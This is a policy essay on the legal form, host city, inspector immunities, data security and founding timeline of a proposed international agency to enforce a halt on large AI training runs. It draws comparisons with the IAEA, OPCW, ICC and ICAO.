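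The IAEA's archives are inviolable "wherever located". The definition of archives includes films and sound recordings, so a modern version would presumably cover hard drives. Austria may not censor or intercept the IAEA's official messages, which can be sent in code or in sealed bags. Nobody can sue the IAEA unless it waives its immunity, and even then the person suing cannot seize its property. It pays no taxes, imports scientific equipment without duties or restrictions, and can hold and move money in any currency. During a power cut, Austria has to treat the IAEA's needs as equal to those of its own essential services, which would be useful for an agency with many servers.

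Austria must also admit delegates, staff, experts on missions and observers from non-member states. It has to issue their visas free of charge and "as promptly as possible", and it cannot keep anyone out because of their official work for the agency. A halt agency could copy nearly all of this but should replace "as promptly as possible" with a deadline of, say, 48 hours.

### Where inspectors get their immunity

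When an inspector travels from Vienna to a data centre in Texas, the inspector's immunity there depends on what the United States has accepted, because the agency's headquarters agreement with Austria applies only in Austria.

UN specialized agencies rely on a convention that the General Assembly adopted in 1947, which gives them and their officials immunity in the countries that have joined it. Each country chooses which agencies to apply the convention to, so each would have to add a halt agency separately. The United States has never joined. It instead protects international organizations that the president designates under a 1945 law, and the president can later reduce or withdraw that protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that this law does not generally protect organizations from lawsuits over commercial activities. Making the halt agency a UN specialized agency would therefore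 not automatically give its inspectors immunity in the United States, which has the most AI chips.

The IAEA has its own convention, the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (IAEA, 1967), which its Board approved in 1959. According to the text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), countries may not arrest inspectors, seize their baggage or violate the secrecy of their papers. Inspectors also keep their immunity from legal action over their official work after they leave the job. But a country can belong to the IAEA without joining this convention, and some that joined attached conditions. Indonesia's reservation, in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, would let the International Court of Justice hear a dispute only if every party to the dispute agreed.

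The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it puts inspectors' immunities in the treaty itself. The OPCW signs further agreements with individual countries, but its inspectors do not have to wait for them. Within 30 days of receiving the list of inspectors, each member must give them visas valid for at least two years. It can reject an inspector only before the OPCW announces an inspection. The United States and China have accepted these rules for chemical plants.

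A club without a treaty usually has no legal existence of its own, so it cannot sign a lease or claim immunity. The FATF works from the Paris headquarters of the OECD, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group uses Japan's diplomatic mission in Vienna as its point of contact. But an organization can get full protection without belonging to the UN. Interpol is outside the UN, and an agreement published by the Austrian Parliament makes the seat of an Interpol academy inviolable. The two-country coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could write immunities into its founding agreement.

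If inspectors misread a power log and shut down a legal data centre for a week, their immunity would prevent its owner from suing them. The IAEA's convention, as published in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, requires the agency to provide another way of settling private claims. A halt agency should have a claims panel and a fund to pay compensation. Otherwise companies would have a good reason to lobby their governments against admitting inspectors.

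### Visas in New York

The United States promised in the 1947 Headquarters Agreement not to impose "any impediments" on representatives of member states travelling to the UN, whatever its relations with their governments. Washington has said that it can still refuse visas for reasons of security, terrorism and foreign policy, according to The Indian Express' *Can US deny visas to foreign officials attending UN General Assembly?*

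In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the General Assembly. The Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where he spoke that December. In 2014 the United States refused a visa to the man Iran had chosen as its UN ambassador, and Iran complained to a UN committee.

The State Department barred the Palestinian delegation in 2025, so the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, had to address the Assembly by video. It denied the delegation visas again in September 2026, partly because the Palestinian Authority had pursued legal action against Israel in international courts, as Lee (2026) reported in *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*. Palestinian diplomats already accredited in New York could still attend. Iran's leaders received visas that month,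 but the United States restricted their travel and banned them from buying certain American products.

Visa disputes with the host state have affected even the Security Council. In May 2026 Russia complained that a US visa refusal had kept one of its officials from a Council debate, and called the refusal disrespectful to China, which held the presidency, according to PassBlue's *US Blocks VIPs From Iran and Russia* (2026). An American official replied that the United States took its obligations seriously, according to DZRH's *Russia says US did not grant visa for official*.

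The UN can do little about a refusal. A committee has handled such complaints since 1971, but it can only report and make recommendations, according to its chair in a statement from Cyprus's UN mission (2025). The Headquarters Agreement also provides for arbitration, but the United States never arbitrated over its attempt to close the PLO's mission in New York, even though the International Court of Justice advised in 1988 that it had to.

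A halt agency could let delegates speak and vote by secure video, so that a host state could not change the result of a council vote by refusing a visa. Remote work would be harder for staff, because some would need to handle secret evidence in person. An agency based in New York but outside the UN system would have even less protection than a UN body there, since the 1947 headquarters agreement would not cover it.

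### Spies in The Hague

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their hired car contained an antenna and other equipment for breaking into the organization's wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the Skripal poisoning and a suspected chemical attack in Syria. The Dutch expelled the four, who carried diplomatic passports, the same day, and Russia called their trip routine.

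The officers had also planned to travel to Switzerland, where the laboratory at Spiez analysed samples for the OPCW. Outside laboratories working for a halt agency would need the same protection as its headquarters, since a spy would try whichever was easier to enter.

In 2022 the Dutch turned away another Russian officer, who had posed as a Brazilian to take up an internship at the International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague. No immunity clause could have stopped either operation, so the host needs a capable intelligence service. But that service can also eavesdrop on the agency, which is one reason to prefer a host with little to gain from the agency's secrets.

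### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The ICC is an autonomous treaty organization with a UN relationship agreement, the form that would otherwise suit a halt agency well. In 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The United States and Israel are not members and reject its authority over their citizens. Since February 2025, the United States has shown that it can badly disrupt such a body from outside its host country.

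The United States began by sanctioning individuals, who by August 2026 included nine of the International Criminal Court's 18 judges, according to Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026). One of them, Kimberly Prost of Canada, lost credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands, as Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* recounts.

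On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Americans may now deal with it only under a licence or exemption, and foreign companies risk penalties if they pay it through an American bank, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. A temporary licence allows payment of salaries, rent and members' contributions until 7 April 2027. A separate licence with no end date lets American companies supply cloud storage and office software.

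The court had prepared for US sanctions. Registrar Osvaldo Zavala Giler said it spent six months replacing American software and 20 months protecting its finances, according to Habertürk's *UCM'den AB'ye ABD yaptırımlarına karşı "bir an önce" harekete geçme çağrısı*. It moved contracts into euros and had all its staff open European bank accounts. Only a few of the dozens of banks it once used still work with it. Reuters' *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports* (2026) describes how the court replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative, and paid staff months in advance.

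The Netherlands may be unable to protect the International Criminal Court even if it keeps every promise in its host-state agreement. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) points out that Dutch banks might stop serving the court for fear of American fines. The European Union could use its Blocking Statute, a 1996 law that can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the European Commission to apply it before the temporary licence expires. But in early December the EU's justice commissioner declined to say whether the Commission would, according to Anews' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026). By then, the Commission had only published a notice reassuring companies that they should keep serving the court.

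A halt agency could provoke a similar dispute, because the draft treaties claim authority over chips in countries that never join. In *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Marc Weller writes that the ICC defends its own claim by arguing that its 120 founding states could create an institution with standing towards every country, as the UN's founders did. He calls this "somewhat daring". The United States would probably be no more persuaded by the same argument from a halt agency it had left.

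Closer ties to the UN might protect the agency a little from US sanctions. The United States has apparently never put a UN specialized agency on a sanctions list. It has, however, sanctioned a UN special rapporteur, an independent human rights expert (Steptoe, *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court*, 2026).

### Inspectors, instruments and data

The recent drafts would give a state 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, which leaves no time for a visa application. A halt treaty should provide inspectors with two-year visas, like those OPCW inspectors receive, and station some inspectors permanently in the United States and China. The IAEA has regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo for similar reasons. A government could follow resident inspectors to learn where they were going, so headquarters should tell them their destination only at the last moment.

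A company would fear that the inspectors' equipment was secretly copying its model weights, and the inspectors would fear that somebody had tampered with it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country's officials can check equipment against an approved list when it arrives, with the inspectors present. A halt agency could bring two identical sets, let the country choose one to take apart, and use the other. The agency's treaty would also have to exempt the equipment from export controls, because some of it might contain advanced chips.

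The agency could keep its chip register on its own computers without much difficulty. At a thousand characters per chip, a register of 50 million chips would take up about 50 gigabytes, less than an ordinary laptop can hold. Storing it with a cloud company would add a needless risk that a government could obtain it. American courts can order American cloud companies to produce data they control in any country, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. A clause making the agency's archives inviolable might defeat such an order in court, but only if the company refused to comply or told the agency about the order.

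Analysing a suspicious model takes a lot of computing power, and the agency would have to get its AI chips from suppliers that the United States or China could influence. The founders should therefore give the agency a small cluster of chips at the start, with enough spare parts for several years. Members should be able to inspect the cluster, since it could also be used to train models.

A halt agency should also arrange accounts at two or three central banks before it needs them and keep its reserves in several currencies. In December 2026 Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights proposed that the ICC open an account at the European Central Bank, according to Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*. The treaty could also forbid members to sanction the agency or its staff, but this would not bind a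 superpower that had left.

### Six possible seats

A good host state would be neutral between the United States and China and already have diplomatic missions from most countries. It would be able to protect the agency's computers from spies and foreign court orders. It would also be some distance from the main AI developers, so that neither they nor their governments controlled the agency's surroundings.

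| City | Neutrality | Existing missions | Secure computing | Distance from main developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Neutral, but applies EU sanctions on Russia | Nearly every country | Good; outside EU and American jurisdiction | Far from their headquarters, but several have offices in Zurich |
| Vienna | Neutral by law; EU member | Most countries, many with experience of nuclear inspections | IAEA experience with secret data; many foreign spies | Far |
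| The Hague | NATO member; restricts exports of chipmaking machines to China | Many embassies, which also deal with the OPCW | Strong record against spies | Far from AI developers, but in the same country as ASML, which makes the machines |
| Singapore | Good relations with both powers | Many embassies, few staff for multilateral work | Large data-centre industry; subject to American chip licences | Near data centres that Chinese companies rent |
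| New York | Poor | Every UN member | Under American law | In the same country as the leading American companies |
| Shanghai | Poor | Mainly consulates | Under Chinese law and internet controls | In the same country as the leading Chinese companies |

Neither New York nor Shanghai is neutral enough, although New York hosts the UN and Shanghai will host the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Hague has the best security record, but Beijing would have reason to object to the Netherlands, which helps deny China chipmaking machines. Singapore would be a good place for a regional office. If the headquarters were there, many governments would have to send new diplomats, and inspectors would have to investigate rented data centres in the host's own region.

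Vienna seems slightly better than Geneva, because diplomats there already argue about inspections and Austria could offer the new agency much the same terms it gives the IAEA. Vienna's greatest weakness is espionage. Austrian law has long been lenient towards spying that does not target Austria, so the government would have to make spying on the agency a serious crime. If Austria refused, Geneva would be the better choice.

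The agency should negotiate terms with the host state before it commits to a city. During the 1996 talks on the nuclear test ban, negotiators decided to put Austria's promises as host of the preparatory commission into a draft agreement, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Informe del Colaborador de la Presidencia* (1996).

The choice of headquarters depends only partly on the agency's legal form. A UN agency or an autonomous organization would probably want a neutral seat with many diplomatic missions. A coalition of the United States and China might prefer equal offices in Washington and Beijing, with only a small secretariat elsewhere.

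### Keeping data away from headquarters

The agency could keep its data and its diplomats in different places. The IAEA runs laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, under a separate agreement with Austria. The EU agency that runs Europe's border databases has its headquarters in Estonia, its main data centre in France and a backup in Austria. Estonia keeps copies of government records in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" with immunities like those of a diplomatic mission.

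A halt agency based in Vienna could keep encrypted copies of its chip register in Geneva and Singapore. It could split the key among five officials in different countries, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any three of them together could open the register, but any two would learn nothing about the key. A host that seized one copy could not read it, and the agency could keep working from the others.

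The most dangerous evidence, such as model weights and training records, should stay in the country it came from. The agency would keep American evidence in a sealed room in the United States and Chinese evidence in a sealed room in China, each with its own immunities. Headquarters would hold only a digital fingerprint of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If the US government broke into the American room, it would learn little about China and could not change the evidence unnoticed. It could still destroy the evidence, so the agency would need to write up its findings quickly and send them abroad.

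Each extra site would need guards, technicians and an agreement with another host state, and would give spies another place to attack. Three copies of the register seem enough. The agency could start with one sealed room in each superpower.

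## How long it takes to establish an international organization

A halt treaty would bind nobody until enough governments had ratified it, even if its headquarters were ready. Of the organizations in the table below, the fastest took nine months to go from proposal to first real decision, and the slowest took thirteen years to reach its first inspection. The nuclear test ban organization still cannot inspect anything thirty years after governments signed its treaty.

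### Eight founding dates

The number in brackets after a date is the number of months since the previous step. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), based in Abu Dhabi, advises governments, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is a development bank that China founded in Beijing.

| Organization | Placement | Proposal | Signature | Entry into force | First inspection or decision |
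|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | UN specialized agency | September 1944 | December 1944 (3) | April 1947 (28) | August 1945, by a provisional predecessor |
| IAEA | Autonomous treaty organization | December 1953 | October 1956 (34) | July 1957 (9) | Inspections from about 1962 |
| OPCW | Autonomous treaty organization | April 1984 | January 1993 (105) | April 1997 (51) | Inspections from June 1997 (2) |
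| Test-ban organization | Autonomous treaty organization | January 1994 | September 1996 (32) | Not in force | No inspections |
| IRENA | Autonomous treaty organization | April 2008 | January 2009 (9) | July 2010 (18) | First assembly, April 2011 (9) |
| AIIB | Autonomous treaty organization | October 2013 | June 2015 (20) | December 2015 (6) | First loans, June 2016 (6) |
| WAICO | Autonomous treaty organization | July 2025 | July 2026 (12) | Unconfirmed | None reported |
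| FATF | Club body | July 1989 | No treaty | No treaty | Recommendations, April 1990 (9) |

These eight organizations are too few for statistics, and they were chosen because they are well known or do work similar to a halt agency's. Most of them also succeeded. The record would look worse if the list included the International Trade Organization. Governments signed its charter in Havana in 1948, but the US Congress never approved it and the organization never opened. The starting dates are also debatable. The table measures the OPCW's time from the first full American draft of the chemical weapons treaty, although diplomats in Geneva had taken up the subject in 1968.

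With those warnings, whether an organization is inside or outside the UN seems to explain very little of how long it takes to establish. Excluding the test ban, the autonomous organizations took between 6 and 51 months from signature to entry into force. ICAO, the only specialized agency in this comparison, fell within that range at 28 months. The FATF was quick because it had no treaty to ratify, and because following recommended banking rules is far less demanding for a government than opening its data centres.

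A tie to the UN added almost no time to establishing the IAEA or the OPCW. The IAEA's relationship agreement with the UN took effect less than four months after its Statute did. The OPCW had been carrying out inspections for more than three years when it signed its agreement in October 2000.

### What takes the time

Governments agree on a text quickly if it requires little of them or leaves out whatever they can't settle. The conference that wrote ICAO's treaty lasted 37 days, partly because the delegates moved the dispute over airlines' commercial rights into separate agreements. WAICO's members signed just under a year after the proposal, which Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) dates to 26 July 2025. They signed before settling WAICO's leadership and governance, which were still undecided in August 2026, according to SESEC's *After the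 World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

The chemical weapons treaty is the better guide to negotiating a halt, because its negotiators had to agree on inspections. The American draft of 1984 included very intrusive ones. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, and the United States then became nervous about opening its own secret sites. Halt negotiators would have the same argument about military data centres. They would also have to write a lot of technical text. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves the precise definition of an AI chip, the list of factories to watch and the methods for monitoring them to future annexes.

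After signature, how soon a treaty takes effect depends on its own rules. The IAEA needed 18 ratifications, as UIA's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* records, and three of them had to come from a list of five leading nuclear states. ICAO needed 26. The chemical weapons treaty could take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The AIIB needed only ten, but those members had to hold half of its capital.

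A low ratification threshold speeds up a treaty only if states want to ratify quickly. In June 2023 the leaders of IGAD, a bloc of East African states, adopted a new treaty that needed ratification by two-thirds of the members. That meant only five ratifications, but the treaty did not take effect until November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Horn of Africa Bloc Treaty Takes Effect*. The bloc already had a secretariat and an older agreement to work under, so its members lost little by waiting.

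A treaty is much more likely to be blocked if it names the countries that must ratify it than if it requires a high number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't take effect until 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Because of these nine states, the treaty is not in force, even though more than 170 others have ratified it.

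A halt treaty has to require ratification by the United States and China, since it would be pointless without either one, but it should name no other country. Ten more ratifications, from any countries, would be enough to give the agency a council. It would be a mistake to copy the AIIB and count shares of the world's chips instead of countries, because the United States has about 72 percent of the chips and could reach an 80 percent threshold with a few allies and without China.

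The last delay comes after the treaty enters into force. The IAEA's Board did not approve its first general rules for safeguards until 1961, because members disagreed about how intrusive safeguards should be, so inspectors started work about five years after the agency was founded. National laws can take as long. The United States ratified the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997 but did not pass the law to implement it until October 1998 or finish the regulations for industry until the end of 1999. OPCW inspectors first visited an American chemical company in May 2000, three years after they had begun work elsewhere. If American law delayed a halt agency's inspections in the same way, the agency would spend three years inspecting countries that have hardly any chips.

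### What has shortened the wait

The OPCW could inspect within weeks of entry into force because a preparatory commission had spent four years in The Hague writing procedures, buying equipment and training inspectors. The test-ban commission has gone further, building most of a worldwide network of over 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. But it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. A preparatory commission for a halt could likewise collect voluntary chip registers and practise inspections at data centres whose owners agreed, but still have no right to enter a building where a violation was suspected.

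Provisional application can supply that right. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may agree to apply a treaty before it enters into force. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, the treaty would not normally have bound it for another thirty days, but it promised to comply at once. OPCW inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, before the thirty days had passed.

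However, a state can normally end provisional application by announcing that it does not intend to join the treaty, so a government could escape the twelve months' notice in the draft halt treaties. Article 25 lets negotiators agree on a different rule, and they should write the same notice period into the provisional terms. Governments may be wary of that. Russia applied an energy treaty provisionally from 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 arbitrators ordered it to pay $50 billion to the former owners of the oil company Yukos.

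ICAO's founders signed a separate interim agreement on the same day as the permanent treaty, and it took effect six months later, in June 1945. It created a provisional organization whose council met in Montreal that August, twenty months before ICAO itself existed. The United States accepted the interim agreement without a Senate vote, which was possible because the provisional body could do little more than give advice. The Senate did not approve the permanent treaty until July 1946. An American president could probably join a similar advisory body for AI without a Senate vote, though not the ban itself.

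Governments can set up international arrangements faster after a crisis. After the Chernobyl accident on 26 April 1986, they wrote a treaty obliging countries to report nuclear accidents that could cross borders, and it was in force by 27 October. It helped that the treaty needed only three states to take effect, required them to provide information but not access, and could rely on the existing IAEA to receive the reports. Syria's case was also quick because an organization with trained inspectors already existed. Governments can prepare for a crisis by having a draft text and trained staff ready. But relying on a crisis to bring about a halt means gambling that people can recover from the first serious accident.

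### The forecasts

Whether these intervals are too long depends on when dangerous AI arrives, and forecasters disagree by decades. At the early end, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on the forecaster, for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. At the late end, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

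The two forecasts are about different events. One is about an automated coder, and the panel's is roughly about an AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work. The coder could arrive well before that AI, and neither is superintelligence. The coder matters for a halt because it could speed up the research that makes training cheaper.

If the 2050 date is right, governments could take as long as they did with the OPCW, thirteen years from first draft to first inspection, and still have about a decade left. Only the fastest precedents would be quick enough if the date is mid-2028. Slow ratification would also make violations harder to find, because the computation needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, it would fall more than a hundredfold in 51 months, the time between the Chemical Weapons Convention's opening for signature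 and its entry into force.

A government that cannot tell which forecast to believe should build the inspectorate for the early one. Inspectors who are ready ten years too soon cost some salaries and a building. (Banning large training runs ten years too soon would cost a great deal more, so this is an argument for a preparatory commission and does not settle when the ban should start.)

### A treaty signed in July 2027

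Suppose governments sign a halt treaty on 1 July 2027. This is optimistic, since the United States and China have not begun to negotiate one, and only ICAO's treaty, of those in the table, went from proposal to signature in six months or less. The next table applies the pace of earlier treaties to each placement, then adds the 120 days that the September 2025 draft gives states to hand over their chip registers, after which routine inspections could start. For the club, it uses the pace of the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

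| Placement | Pace | In force | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club of the United States and China | Missile treaty of 1987 | Late December 2027 | Late April 2028 |
| UN specialized agency with an interim agreement | ICAO's predecessor | End of December 2027 | End of April 2028 |
| Autonomous treaty organization | IAEA | Early April 2028 | Early August 2028 |
| UN specialized agency without an interim agreement | ICAO | Late October 2029 | Late February 2030 |
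| Autonomous treaty organization | OPCW | Mid-October 2031 | Mid-February 2032 |

Interim agreements and ratification rules affect how long it takes to establish the agency far more than whether it is inside or outside the United Nations. The fastest club and the fastest UN agency differ by only about a week. The specialized agency takes 22 months longer without an interim agreement, and the autonomous organization takes three and a half years longer if it copies the OPCW's ratification rules instead of the IAEA's.

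The comparison still slightly favors the UN, because ICAO's predecessor only advised governments, while an interim halt agency would seek to inspect buildings. The 1987 missile treaty is a more demanding precedent. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 less than six months after signature, and the first inspectors went out on 1 July 1988. They could start a month after the treaty entered into force because the two sides had exchanged lists of their missiles and bases when they signed. If the United States and China exchanged similar lists for chips at signature, their inspectors could begin in late January 2028. An agency with more members could save about three months the same way.

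A treaty between two countries can also be slow to take effect. The START treaty was signed in 1991 but didn't enter into force until 1994, because the Soviet Union broke up after the signing and four of its successor states had to accept the terms.

All these dates also assume that Congress passes a law letting inspectors into private data centres before the treaty takes effect. If that law took as long as the chemical weapons law did, the club's first inspection of an American company would come around the end of 2030, after both early forecasts. So the American law should be ready for a vote on the same day as the treaty, whether the negotiators place the agency inside or outside the United Nations.

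### Starting small and joining the UN later

Governments could form a coalition early and tie it to the UN later. Scher and colleagues propose the first step, and their coalition could then negotiate a relationship agreement with the UN, as the OPCW did.

The legal steps are easy, but organizations have often delayed taking them. In 1951 a group of mostly Western governments set up a provisional committee outside the UN to move migrants out of Europe. It later became the International Organization for Migration, which joined the UN system in 2016, 65 years after the committee was set up. The FATF also began as a temporary body, and its members kept renewing its mandate until they made it open-ended in 2019.

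Governments began to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in January 1948, as a stopgap until the International Trade Organization opened. It ran for 47 years, until the WTO replaced it. Its membership grew from 23 to more than 120, and tariffs fell a long way. But the provisional terms let members keep older laws that conflicted with much of the agreement, and some of those exemptions lasted as long as the agreement did. A halt that began with an exemption for, say, military clusters already in use might still have it decades later, which could defeat the purpose of the halt.

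The founders of a coalition would also have little reason to replace its temporary form, because each would lose some control.

ICAO's founders limited the interim period to three years, and the permanent organization replaced the provisional one after 22 months. A halt agency can't copy this clause exactly, because the ban would also end if the three years passed without a permanent treaty. A founder that wanted to resume training would only have to delay the treaty until then.

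The founding agreement should instead keep the limits in force whatever happens and end only the founders' exclusive control, on a fixed date set for electing a wider council. If the founders stalled the election, they would lose their privileges but the ban would remain. Scher and colleagues' rules let the United States and China together amend anything, including this clause, so changing it would have to require the consent of most other members. Washington and Beijing would resist that. Other governments should ask for the clause before they join, when they have the most leverage because the coalition still needs Taiwan's factories and the Netherlands' machines.
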